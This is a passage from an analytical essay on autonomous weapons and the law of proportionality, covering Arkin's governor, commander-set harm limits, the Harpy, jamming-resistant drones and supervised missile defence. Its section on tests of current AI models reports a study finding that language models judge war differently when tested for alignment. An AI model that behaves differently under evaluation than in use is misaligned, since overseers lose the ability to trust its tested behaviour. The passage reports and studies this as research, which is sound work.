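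The example also shows a legal flaw in the published algorithm, which stops at the first weapon that passes and so never considers the light missile. That missile is only slightly less likely than the small bomb to destroy the launcher and would cause an eighth of the harm. If the drone fired a second missile whenever the first missed, and nobody moved in the meantime, the chance of success would rise to 0.96 (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) and the expected harm only to 0.12 (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1). Both figures are better than the large bomb's. An army that could do this would break the duty of precaution by dropping the small bomb, even though that bomb's expected harm of 0.8 is under the cap. Programmers could easily correct the flaw by making the software compare all the weapons before choosing, but they would still have to decide how much effectiveness an army must give up to spare a civilian.

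### The operator's override

An operator can reverse the governor's decision in either direction. One person can stop a shot immediately, but firing against the governor's decision requires two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, to each enter a code. The screen lists every rule the shot would break, and the operator has to acknowledge each one. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and to international authorities. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, advised against using the override to fire and thought it might be wise to leave it out, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing".

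Arkin's design makes it easier for the operator to stop a shot than to force one, which fits the legal duty to cancel an attack that has become unlawful. The operator also needs the stop button because the algorithm takes the target's importance as given and, like Schmitt and Thurnher's fixed ceiling, doesn't account for changes during the mission.

The same team designed a "responsibility advisor" for use before the mission. The operator reads and ticks each of the robot's obligations in turn, then types their name to accept responsibility. This would help a court establish who sent the weapon and on what instructions, but it would not help with failures that nobody could have foreseen.

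### What the simulations showed

Arkin and colleagues described two simulated missions of an unmanned aircraft. In one, enemy fighters had gathered in a cemetery for a funeral, as a group of Taliban had in 2006 when the US military declined to bomb them. The governor blocked the attack because of the rule about cultural landmarks. It never reached the proportionality calculation, so this test shows only that the software can apply a fixed prohibition.

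The other mission did test proportionality. A convoy was passing between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The programmers had given the aircraft's Hellfire missiles a 20% chance of destroying a small convoy and its 500-pound bombs a 90% chance. The governor chose a bomb and found a release position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The program worked as designed, but the result depended on the rank that people had given the convoy, and Arkin and colleagues described its importance as "relatively low" in one passage and "moderate" in another. In their table, moving a target from rank 2 to rank 3 changes the accepted harm to civilians from low to medium.

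The team did not test the hardest part, recognising who and what is on the ground, and called accurate identification of targets "a major assumption" of the research. They used invented weapon data, and their published tests did not compare the governor's choices with those of officers. To test the advisor, one of the experimenters played an inexperienced user and confirmed that it displayed the right obligations. The team left it to later experiments to find out whether such advice makes operators more likely to obey the law. Arkin and colleagues described the work as "proof of concept only". Arkin later told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers on such projects hand in their work and get "little or no feedback", and that only the Defense Department could say whether it meant to use the design.

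### Three ways to avoid asking the machine

Arkin's prototype leaves the value judgment to whoever fills in the table. Zając adopts that division of labour as a principle. He accepts that software without human-level understanding cannot judge whether harm is excessive, but argues that commanders can often make that judgment for it in advance, or avoid the need for one.

Zając's simplest proposal is to use the weapons only where there are no civilians. He thinks this covers most targets at sea, nearly all in the air, and some on land, in deserts, polar regions and closed military zones. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso had objected that an autonomous weapon confined in this way would be pointlessly expensive. Zając replies that weapons could still transform air and naval warfare even if they held fire whenever the expected civilian harm was more than negligible. This is his safest proposal,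 because no one has to weigh harm against advantage. But it depends on the area being empty of civilians, and merchant ships and airliners use the same sea and sky.

For an important target in a populated place, a commander could weigh the expected harm against the military advantage for that one target, then set a limit on the harm the weapon may cause. Pilots already fly missions under such limits, and Zając sees no moral difference in giving the same instruction to a machine. He adds that a pilot who wants the strike to go ahead may lower the estimate of harm, which software has no motive to do. However, the commander's judgment has an "expiry date", because a target's value can change. A rail link will probably be as valuable tomorrow as it is today, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defence may lose its importance within an hour.

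The "price tag" extends this method from one target to a whole class. Commanders would decide how much civilian harm is acceptable for destroying a tank, a supply truck or an air-defence vehicle in a given sector of the front, and the weapon would search for such targets by itself. Zając limits the idea to attacks on equipment in conventional wars of attrition, where destroying a tank nearly always has some value. Of the three methods, the price tag is the most useful to an army and the hardest to defend, because the commander sets the acceptable harm without knowing where the target will be or what it will be doing.

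### When the value of a tank changes

Lieutenant Colonel Kevin Coble's main example in the Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (2025) is a good test of assigning a military value to a target, though Coble, a US Army lawyer, was not writing about autonomous weapons. An enemy tank on a hilltop beside several homes is holding up an infantry battalion of about 1,000 soldiers. Destroying the tank would let the offensive continue, so the attack may be proportionate even though it would wreck the homes and kill or injure people inside. In a second scenario, the same battalion is defending a town, its troops are hidden and spread out, and a similar tank approaches slowly. Destroying that tank would still bring an advantage, but a smaller one, so the same harm to civilians may be excessive.

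Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reasonable commander would accept up to 3 expected casualties for the tank on the hill and up to 0.5 for the tank near the town. A single limit of 1.75 for both tanks, halfway between the two, would permit attacks near the town that cause up to 3.5 times the acceptable harm. A limit of 0.5 would be lawful in both cases but would rule out some lawful attacks on the hill.

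Zając answers this objection by counting only the minimum advantage of depriving the enemy of a tank. The weapon treats any extra value the tank has in the current battle as zero, so it would attack less readily than a soldier who understood the situation. This answer works if commanders assign each target the lowest value it could have during the mission, rather than an average. But sometimes that value is close to zero, as when the crew has abandoned the tank or the enemy unit is about to surrender. Zając admits that a weapon may well fail to recognise an abandoned vehicle. He replies that soldiers make the same mistake, that destroying the vehicle at least keeps the enemy from recovering it, and that commanders must allow for such errors.

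He is less convincing on how long a price remains valid. The legal scholar Markus Wagner wrote that nobody can determine in advance what destroying a radar installation at a particular moment will be worth. Zając responds that an estimate made an hour or several hours ahead is often good enough, since armies could not otherwise use artillery or torpedoes, which also take time to arrive. Yet he suggests elsewhere that commanders might set the prices "every few days". The comparison with artillery supports a delay of minutes, perhaps of hours, but not of days on a moving front. Some advantages are even briefer. Coble notes that destroying an air-defence system is worth much more while friendly bombers are flying past it.

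### No common unit

Assigning values to targets also requires a way to weigh tanks against lives. The international lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck has said that it is "impossible to state that a factory is worth x civilians". Zając agrees that no exact figure exists but thinks reasonable people can agree on limits. He writes that killing a hundred civilians to destroy one tank is nearly always excessive, while killing one usually is not. A commander can stay near the lower limit and attack only when the harm is clearly acceptable.

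An experiment shows how widely people may disagree between those limits. For *Unreliable Protection* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Statman, the public policy scholar Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and others gave participants two wartime scenarios and asked how much civilian harm would be legitimate. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they were 289 academic experts from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. Unlike the laypeople, the experts and officers responded well to the relevant facts, but the experts did not converge on a number, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American ones. Sulitzeanu-Kenan said the researchers had hoped experts would supply the "coefficient" that turns military value into a permitted number of deaths, "but they couldn't". A later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, concluded that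 this disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance.

These results count against setting a numerical rate for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, but they also count against human commanders, who use some such rate whenever they approve a strike. If the rate is written down, lawyers can at least examine it before anyone dies and compare it with those of other units. Winter proposes building on Bentham's methods but leaves the algorithms, and therefore the rate, to officials and programmers. He also treats proportionality as a test of whether the gain outweighs the harm, whereas the rule prohibits only excessive harm. Harm and advantage are not always separate, either. Coble points out that in a war against insurgents, killing civilians can itself reduce the military advantage.

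*The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, warns that over-reliance on computational models may displace human judgment of the particular case and make civilian harm seem normal. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) similarly objects to replacing legal judgment with statistical inference. Zając answers that societies already trust formulas drafted by experts when lives are at stake, for example in emergency triage and the distribution of COVID vaccines. The comparison is imperfect, because triage formulas are used to decide whom to help first, not how many people an army may kill for its own advantage.

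Routine use of a per-target limit can also let casualties add up. If the limit is one expected civilian casualty per launcher, and weapons destroy 50 launchers with 0.8 expected casualties each, the expected total is 40. Every strike is under the limit, but no one has judged whether 40 is acceptable. A cap on the total for each mission would force someone to make that judgment.

### Tests of current AI models

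Arkin's governor could only apply rules that people had written for it. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can take a description of an attack and generate an argument about whether it is proportionate, so researchers can now test how well a machine makes the judgment itself. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested current models and military lawyers or officers on the same proportionality cases. Even without agreed right answers, researchers could check whether the models' answers fall within the range of the human answers and change in response to the same facts.

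The closest work, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), had no human participants. It gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and asked them to recommend a course of action. Three experts in military law wrote checklists for scoring the answers, including one that compares expected advantage with expected harm. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law in 92.0% of the places where a legal limit applied. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0%, while three large open models scored between 75.6% and 82.2%. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38%. The strongest models usually avoided blatant errors but sometimes misjudged proportionality when an attack had several competing objectives.

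These scores are hard to interpret as a measure of judgment. They cover the whole law of war and don't include a separate result for proportionality. The checklists turned the rule into items that a machine could verify, so a high score means that a model's recommendation matched the experts' list. The three AI models that did the scoring were also among the nine being tested. Without officers' scores on the same scenarios, nobody can say whether a human staff would do better or worse than 92%.

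Other tests are less directly about proportionality. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of military doctrine, the best of a group of older models scored above 0.93 in most categories but did less well on moral reasoning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measured how often models in simulated conflicts chose civilian targets, which concerns distinction, and how often they chose sites with both civilian and military uses, where someone would still have to assess proportionality. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) varied the forecast number of civilian victims and four other factors, and collected 12,800 judgments from 20 models, but the models were judging whether to start a war. The effect described in its title matters for the design of proportionality tests, because a model may answer differently in an evaluation than in use.

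Researchers have compared models directly with human professionals on other legal questions. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) compared models with human judges on a war crimes appeal about aiding and abetting, and found the models more formalistic. In a follow-up on a car accident case, the models mostly responded to differences in the law and ignored which party was more sympathetic, while neither factor influenced 61 professional judges. Such consistency is useful where the law provides a clear rule, but less so for applying a standard like "excessive".

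One large experiment involved soldiers, but it tested how they use AI. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of the study, in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting aid. They tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when expected civilian harm was high, and explanations of its output reduced that distrust. The researchers, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), cautioned that this was a single study with clear limitations.

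In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue that a model's score on a fixed test is a poor guide to how it will perform in a military headquarters, where people have seconds to check its output. They add that AI companies' standard safety tests do not cover international law or military decision support. An enemy may also jam an autonomous weapon's link to a large model in a data centre, leaving it with whatever fits on board. Li and colleagues imitated those conditions by running three small models on a laptop. The models complied with the law only 31% to 38.5% of the time and took about half a minute per decision. Compressing them to run faster reduced the lowest score to 7.5%, and they still met a five-second limit in fewer than 15% of the scenarios.

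## Loitering munitions that strike without a further order

Weapons that find their own targets were in service long before large AI models existed. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that can circle over an area until a target appears, then dive onto it and explode. Manufacturers advertise most of these munitions as needing an operator's approval for each strike, but the Israeli Harpy does not need it. In Ukraine, pilots fly attack drones by video link, and many of these drones can now complete an attack after jamming cuts the link. Both kinds of weapon can strike without a further order, but the person who launches a Harpy knows much less than the drone pilot about what it will hit.

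### How the Harpy finds a radar

The Harpy destroys air-defence radars. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in the sales brochure *HARPY* (2025), and advertises that crews can launch it without prior intelligence on where the target is.

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, describes how one such weapon, the Harpy, operates. Before launch, the crew programs it to fly to a defined area, where it circles and searches for radar signals. Its software compares any signal it receives with a stored library of known hostile air-defence radars. If the signal matches one of them, the Harpy dives onto the transmitter. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy automatically aborts the attack.

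People decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, which signals belong in the weapon's library, how close a match must be, and where and when to send the weapon. The Harpy's software then determines which radar it strikes and when, which may be hours after launch. *India's Harpy Drones target enemy radar systems in Pakistan* (Nautiyal, 2025) gives the Harpy's endurance as up to nine hours, while an older account that Sari quotes gives two and a half.

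The Harpy is a fairly easy case under the rule of distinction, because a military radar is a military objective by nature and the weapon identifies it by the hostile signal that makes it a target. Sari therefore places the Harpy at the conservative end of the range of automation.

Proportionality is harder, because a seeker that receives radar signals collects no information about the people near the radar. A radar beside a clinic and an identical one in the desert produce the same match. The munition aborts automatically if the enemy switches off the radar, but not if civilians arrive. The people who plan the launch therefore have to make any judgment about harm to civilians.

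IAI claims great success in combat, but particular strikes are difficult to confirm. In May 2025, Nautiyal reported for the Indian news agency ANI that India had used Harpys against Pakistani air defences. TWZ's *Israeli-Made Harop Attack Drones Launched By India By The Dozens, Pakistan Claims* noted that India had not said what it used, and that Pakistan identified the weapons as Harops. The Harop, a related munition, also has a camera through which an operator can choose and follow a target, so if India used Harops, a person may have selected each radar.

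The newer Mini Harpy carries a radar seeker and a daylight and infrared camera. In *MINI HARPY* (2025), IAI offers automatic search and attack against "stationary and moving targets of all types". The camera could in principle detect bystanders, which the Harpy's seeker cannot. But a weapon that may attack targets of all types lacks the narrow target profile that makes the Harpy comparatively easy to justify.

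### Drones that continue after jamming

Many of the drones in Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) aircraft, which a pilot steers by watching live video. Russian jamming can break the connection to the pilot, often in the last part of the flight. Terminal guidance lets software steer the drone once it has locked on to a target. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed, intercepted by Russian forces, in which a drone locks on and continues its attack after losing the signal.

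AI targeting spread quickly. According to the website Trench Art, short-range FPV drones were the first to receive it on a large scale, in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes separate modules that manufacturers can fit to many kinds of drone, each made up of a compact chip with software and sometimes a camera. One pilot told Reuters about a strike 20 kilometres away on what looked like a Russian tank, which the crew could not have hit without the extra guidance (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025). RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, judged in July that Russian jamming had failed to keep up.

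When a pilot has chosen the tank and the software only completes the approach, the drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. The ICRC excludes weapons that only lock on to a target someone has already defined, and the Geneva draft of June 2026 left out systems whose users determine the specific target. The pilot has seen the tank and at least some of its surroundings shortly before impact, so they can judge proportionality much as a crew firing a guided missile would. But once the link fails, the pilot cannot call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the tank.

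The case is different if the software looks for a target after contact has ended. The Ukrainian ministry quoted in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) says that long-range drones navigate by comparing rivers, roads and other terrain with stored satellite images. For the final approach, they switch from manual to autonomous control, and AI analyses the live video to identify military equipment. This description could fit either a drone that confirms a target its planners chose or one that selects its own target by attacking any suitable vehicle it recognises.

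Outsiders often cannot tell which of these a drone is doing. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* investigates the Hornet, a drone Ukraine uses against Russian supply routes. The Hornet reportedly identifies targets automatically, but the reporters found it very difficult to establish what part AI plays in the decision to strike, and the manufacturer would not comment on the piloting system. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones on both sides still needed an operator to identify a target and generally needed some communication, though the technology is changing quickly.

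The clearest claim of a weapon choosing its own targets concerns the Russian V2U drone. Analysts recovered crashed V2Us and identified the parts that, according to Euromaidan Press's *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*, let the drone fly for up to an hour and strike without human intervention. Wreckage is better evidence of what a drone can do than of what its operators told it to attack on a given flight. By the summer of 2026, there was ample evidence of drones finishing attacks that a pilot had begun, but much less of drones choosing their own targets.

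An earlier episode in Libya is often cited as the first case of a weapon choosing its targets without human help. In March 2020, forces there reportedly used Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions against retreating fighters. A UN panel of experts wrote in 2021 of a true "fire, forget and find" capability, a phrase that describes what the weapon could do. Sari points out that the panel's account, even if accepted in full, does not establish that the munition itself carried out the steps by which armed forces develop, check and approve a target.

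### Judging a strike at activation

Someone who launches a Harpy to search for several hours does not know which radar it will strike, where or when. They therefore seem to lack most of the information that the proportionality rule requires them to weigh.

The ICRC therefore requires "any and all possible strikes" to be lawful, whatever triggers them, anywhere in the area and for as long as the weapon is active. Whoever activates the weapon must also allow for every relevant and reasonably foreseeable change in circumstances. The ICRC considers this assessment possible only under strict constraints, because each extra hour or square kilometre adds outcomes to check.

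A commander can apply this test without knowing which target the weapon will strike, as long as the result would be the same for every possible target. If every radar in the area is far from civilians and worth destroying, it makes no legal difference which one the Harpy strikes. But the commander cannot rely on a guess that the Harpy will probably avoid the radars in villages if there are any.

The test could be impossible to meet if "possible" meant anything conceivable. A bus might break down beside even the most isolated radar, and the law does not forbid a pilot to attack because of so remote a chance. Limiting the test to foreseeable changes makes it more reasonable, since commanders then have to consider a market that opens every morning or refugees moving along the only road, but not every imaginable accident.

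### Where an attack begins and ends

The rules on proportionality apply to "attacks", which Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence against the adversary. The definition does not specify when an attack starts or ends. This rarely matters with a rifle. But if a crew launches a Harpy at noon, and it reaches its search area at one o'clock and detects a radar at five, lawyers could place the start of the attack at any of these times.

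Boulanin and colleagues describe two ways to decide when an attack begins. The first is to ask when a person or object comes into direct danger. That might be when the weapon selects a particular target, or earlier, when it starts searching and puts everything in the area at risk. The second is to look for the act that sets the attack in motion. A CCW protocol on mines seems to take this approach, since it treats placing a mine much as other rules treat an attack. Activating an autonomous weapon resembles placing a mine, except perhaps when a crew activates the weapon far outside its search area.

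The ICRC uses the comparison with mines to support its view that the attack begins at activation. It also argues that people must make the legal assessments and can do so only beforehand, but this will not persuade anyone who thinks a machine may make some of them. The United States interpreted "attack" differently in a 2019 paper, quoted by Boulanin and colleagues, arguing that a single firing might be only part of an attack and that merely activating a weapon might not be one.

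If the attack in the example begins only at five o'clock, the proportionality rule first applies when no person is involved, so either the software judges proportionality or nobody does. A government that prefers this late starting point needs to explain who applies the rule at that moment.

States also disagree about how many strikes make up one attack. The ICRC counts each time the weapon selects and strikes a specific target as a separate attack. On this view, activating a weapon that can strike five vehicles may begin five attacks, each of which must be proportionate. If the whole mission counted as a single attack, the user could weigh the harm from one strike against the gains from the others.

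The ICRC lets a commander consider several strikes together when assessing military advantage, provided they belong to a concerted attack with defined limits. Its example is an air force that sends loitering munitions against enemy radars as part of a larger attack on the enemy's air defences. Destroying one radar may bring little advantage alone but a great deal as part of that attack, and the commander may count this added value for each strike. The ICRC still requires a separate proportionality assessment of each one. If the strikes are not part of such an attack, the commander may count only the advantage each one brings alone. That would usually be the case for munitions that spend a day searching for any vehicle along a front.

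### Twenty radars and a clinic

Suppose an enemy has twenty similar radars in a district. Nineteen stand in open country with nobody near them. The twentieth is beside a clinic with twenty people inside, and a strike on it would be expected to kill or seriously injure all of them. Suppose also that a reasonable commander would accept up to two expected civilian casualties to destroy one radar.

If twenty munitions destroy all twenty radars, the strike beside the clinic is expected to cause twenty casualties and the other nineteen strikes none. The average is one casualty per strike, which is below the commander's limit of two, even though the expected casualties from the strike beside the clinic are ten times that limit.

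The calculation is more troubling when the commander sends only one munition, which is equally likely to find any of the radars. It has a 1 in 20 chance of striking the one beside the clinic, so the expected harm at launch is again one casualty (0.05 × 20 casualties). Planners also use expected values for ordinary strikes, as in the earlier example of the rocket launcher beside a village road. A defender of the weapon could argue that the same arithmetic should apply here.

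The two cases differ in the source of the uncertainty. The planners in the village case knew the target but could not find out exactly who would be at home. Here the clinic's location is known, and its patients face a 5% risk only because the commander has left the choice of radar open. The commander could remove that risk by redrawing the search area. The duty of precaution would require that change wherever feasible, even if one accepted the average as a measure of expected harm. The launch fails the ICRC's test anyway, because one of the possible strikes would be disproportionate.

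The mission may still be disproportionate even if it is treated as one concerted attack. Suppose its purpose is to open a corridor for bombers, and destroying the nineteen isolated radars would be enough. The strike beside the clinic then adds almost nothing to the plan and causes all of the expected casualties. If instead the radar beside the clinic covers the only usable route, destroying it may be worth far more than destroying an ordinary one, and a commander might conceivably accept much greater harm. Someone has to make that judgment about that particular radar, and the Harpy cannot, because its software only matches signals.

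Limits on the mission can remove the problem before launch:

- **Area.** If the commander draws the boundary so that the clinic and a safe margin around it lie outside, only the nineteen isolated radars remain. The expected harm falls to zero for every strike. The air force can leave the last radar alone or attack it with a weapon that lets a person choose the moment.
- **Duration.** Radars move. Suppose one of the isolated radars is on a truck 15 kilometres from a village and can travel at 40 kilometres an hour. In a fifteen-minute mission it could cover 10 kilometres and would not reach the village. In nine hours it could cover 360 kilometres, and the commander's map would be of little use. A short mission also leaves less time for civilians to approach.
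- **Number of strikes.** A cap on strikes is weaker by itself. If the clinic were still inside the area, one strike would carry a 5% chance of hitting the radar beside it, and five strikes on different radars a 25% chance. Combined with a tight boundary, however, a cap does help. If the commander knows of three isolated radars and sends three munitions, none should be left over to attack a fourth radar that arrives later.

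The ICRC wants states to put limits like these into a treaty. The limits have a military drawback, because an enemy may learn where the boundaries are and park its radars where the weapon cannot strike. They also depend on good information, since a boundary protects a clinic that the planners know about but not a tent where medics began treating people that morning.

### Verification after launch

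Sari challenges the idea that a commander can settle all of this at launch. He starts from the duty to do everything feasible to verify that "the objectives to be attacked" are military. He divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the object is a lawful target, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that passed those checks. He calls the last task individuation.

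The argument depends on that task because an attacker can know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object in front of a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Sari finds the same concern with the particular target in the drafting history of the Protocol, in military manuals and in court judgments. The appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal, for example, refused to accept that the general character of a zone made attacks there lawful. NATO doctrine requires forces to identify a target positively just before engaging it, even if headquarters approved the target days earlier.

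An autonomous weapon has no particular target when it is activated, so Sari concludes that nobody can fully fulfil the duty to verify the target at that point. He concludes the same about proportionality, because both the harm and the advantage depend on which object the weapon attacks and what surrounds it.

Sari is persuasive on verification, but he goes further than he needs to in claiming that the proportionality rule applies only once the weapon has chosen a target. Article 57 already governs the decision to launch, and a commander who sends munitions to search among twenty radars can foresee the strike beside the clinic. It makes more sense to require a judgment both before launch and once the weapon has chosen a target. The commander must not launch if a foreseeable strike would be unlawful, and anything the commander could not judge in advance must still be judged later. Sari himself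 insists that no one is excused from the duty because it arises late.

Sari sees three ways to address proportionality after launch. The weapon can send its sensor data to people who make the judgment, but this slows the attack and requires a working link. The weapon can make the judgment itself, although Sari reports near universal agreement that current AI is not sophisticated enough. Or programmers can make it break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. This requires less sophisticated technology but rules out many attacks, and Sari notes that property is harder to avoid than people. A weapon like the Harpy also could not use this method if its only sensor cannot detect civilians or their property.

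Sari argues that the ICRC's position is inconsistent. If people must make every legal assessment before activation, but one necessary step can happen only afterwards, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC would allow some autonomous weapons under limits. Sari therefore thinks it must give up the claim that legal assessments can never be delegated to a machine. In his view, the Protocol lets those responsible rely on machines for any part of verification that the machines can perform to the required standard. But if people could feasibly do that part with greater confidence, the duty to do "everything feasible" requires their involvement, other things being equal.

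The ICRC's partial answer is that machines may carry out technical tasks, but instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own. One could treat the Harpy's signal match as a technical task that applies a legal decision people have already made. Sari replies that matching a signal to a required level of confidence is itself part of verification, so technical and legal work cannot be cleanly separated. This may be mostly a dispute about wording when the target is a radar with a distinctive signal, but it becomes substantive when the weapon has to interpret what it detects.

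Sari's other example is the SPICE-250, a guided munition made by the Israeli company Rafael, with AI that recognises targets by features it has learned from images. In standard use, an operator assigns each munition its target. Sari imagines a similar weapon that searches an area for both mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, ranks the ones it finds and divides the attack among them. Such a weapon would select targets by visual features that are only a proxy for military character. Sari warns that if it could also adjust those features by itself, it would begin to blur the line between applying a legal decision and making one.

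His analysis creates problems for both sides of the debate. It gives supporters of a ban a strong argument against weapons that search among civilians without supervision, because the commander cannot finish the judgment at launch and no existing machine can be trusted to finish it later. But they can no longer argue that the wording of Article 57 always reserves legal assessments for people. Defenders of autonomous weapons can argue for delegating those assessments, but they can no longer say that a human decision at launch is sufficient, as Schmitt and Thurnher, and Heller, tend to suggest. If each target were assigned a limit on acceptable harm, as Zając proposes, the weapon would still have to estimate the harm around the target and compare it with that limit, and someone would have to show that it does this well enough.

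### The comparison with missiles and artillery

Like Zając, who pointed to artillery, other defenders of the compliance position reply that armies already use weapons that nobody can recall after launch. According to Boulanin and colleagues, some states object to reading a general duty of active supervision into the rules on precautions because it could make "fire and forget" missiles, which armed forces already use, unlawful.

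This is a good reply to the claim that a person must be able to judge the situation until impact. It also fits Sari's analysis, because someone who fires a missile at a particular building can identify that building before launch. And it covers the Ukrainian drones that lock on to a target their pilot has chosen. A pilot who loses the link is in much the same position as a missile crew, usually for a shorter time.

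The reply works less well for the Harpy. Someone who fires a cruise missile knows where and roughly when it will strike, and has to estimate only what may change there during the flight. They can study the building, learn who uses it and perhaps watch it until launch. The Harpy's crew has to consider every place in the search area where a radar might be transmitting. The delay may also be far longer, up to nine hours compared with up to fifteen minutes for Heller's cruise missile.

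Still, no sharp line separates the two kinds of weapon. Crews normally fire an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, at a radar they have already located. As Sari notes, if they widen its search so that it may strike any radar of a given class within an area, it starts to resemble the Harpy. A Harpy sent for ten minutes to an isolated site with one known radar differs little from a missile fired at a known radar. The defenders are therefore right that delay alone does not make a weapon unlawful. The important factors are how much can change before it strikes and over how large an area.

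States have not agreed on a maximum time between the legal assessment and the strike. Boulanin and colleagues found a common view that the assessment must come closer to the use of force when the surroundings change quickly or civilians are likely to be present. The chair of the Geneva talks recorded in 2020 that human judgment should be reasonably close in time to an attack. A commander cannot tell from either statement whether two hours is acceptable. Jamming makes the question more pressing because it can cut off the people who might notice that an earlier judgment no longer holds. A commander who expects to lose the link has to choose the area and duration on the assumption that nobody will be able to stop the weapon.

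## Missile defence under human supervision

For more than forty years, some weapons have been able to fire by themselves while a person watches. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against missiles, went into production in 1978, and the US Army fielded the Patriot air-defence battery in 1984. Both are autonomous weapons when their crews switch them to automatic. Unlike the Harpy, they have a supervisor who can stop them, so defenders of the compliance position cite them to show that supervision works. But in 2003 Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft, and the inquiries that followed provide some of the best evidence of how it fails.

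### From detection to firing

The Phalanx combines a search radar, a tracking radar and a gun that fires 4,500 rounds a minute. According to the U.S. Navy, the system can by itself search for and detect objects, evaluate whether they are threats, track them, fire, and assess whether it has destroyed the target. The computer carries out the whole sequence in automatic mode, but in manual mode it only recommends firing and an operator fires the gun. The operator sits at a control panel, usually in the ship's combat information centre, and can break off an engagement. NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the navy's ships, describes such guns as built for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times".

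According to CSIS's *Patriot*, 18 countries operate the Patriot system. Each battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had by then worked on the system for more than 35 years, explains how it works in *Patriot Wars*. The radar detects an object, and software classifies it by its flight path and other characteristics, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The battery also sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which equipment on friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The crew adds information the radar can't detect, such as where friendly aircraft are due to fly. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can abort the missile in flight in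 both modes.

The supervisor sees a symbol on a screen rather than the aircraft itself. The symbol shows how the software has classified the object, so a supervisor who doubts it has to find other evidence quickly. Hawley mainly criticises the automatic mode for giving operators few points at which to influence the process. Patriot's engineers had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, an American system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in air crowded with other traffic, so in 1984 the army advised against using the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for crews to direct each step of an engagement.

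### How long a veto lasts

If the radar detects a missile 10 kilometres away flying at 300 metres per second, the missile will reach the ship in about 33 seconds. The supervisor has less time than that, because the computer needs time to track and classify the missile and the gun must open fire while it is still some way off. Suppose, with invented figures, that tracking and classification take 6 seconds and the gun must start firing when the missile is 2 kilometres away. The missile covers the first 8 kilometres in about 27 seconds, which leaves the supervisor about 21 seconds to look at the screen, work out what the object is and decide whether to stop the gun.

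| Incoming missile | Time to impact | Time for a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s, detected at 10 km | 33 s | 21 s |
| 300 m/s, detected at 5 km | 17 s | 4 s |
| 900 m/s, detected at 10 km | 11 s | 3 s |

Four missiles arriving together at the slower speed, all detected at 10 kilometres, would leave about 5 seconds for each.

A supervisor with twenty-one seconds can check whether an aircraft is expected on that bearing, but one with three seconds has time to press a button and hardly any time to decide whether to. If time runs out, a gun that needs approval does not fire, and the missile may hit the ship. A gun that the supervisor can only veto fires at something nobody has checked. Navies accept this second risk when they expect an attack, so the most carefully considered human decision is often the earlier one to switch the gun to automatic.

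### Why proportionality is usually easy, and when it is not

An incoming missile is a military objective by nature. On the open sea there are usually no civilians near it, and stopping it brings the large and immediate advantage of saving a ship and its crew. A captain can therefore judge proportionality when switching the gun to automatic, and that judgment will hold for any missile that arrives while the sea and sky around the ship stay clear of civilians. The ICRC describes this as typical of present practice, in which armed forces use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or kept out, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time.

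The risk of hitting an airliner makes the decision to fire harder. If there is a 1% chance that an approaching aircraft is an airliner with 200 people on board, the expected toll of shooting it down is two civilian deaths. Lawyers would treat this first as a question of verifying the target. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines three airliner shootdowns in its chapter on human operators: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. Together they killed 764 people. In each case a crew launched the missile, so human presence did not prevent the mistake.

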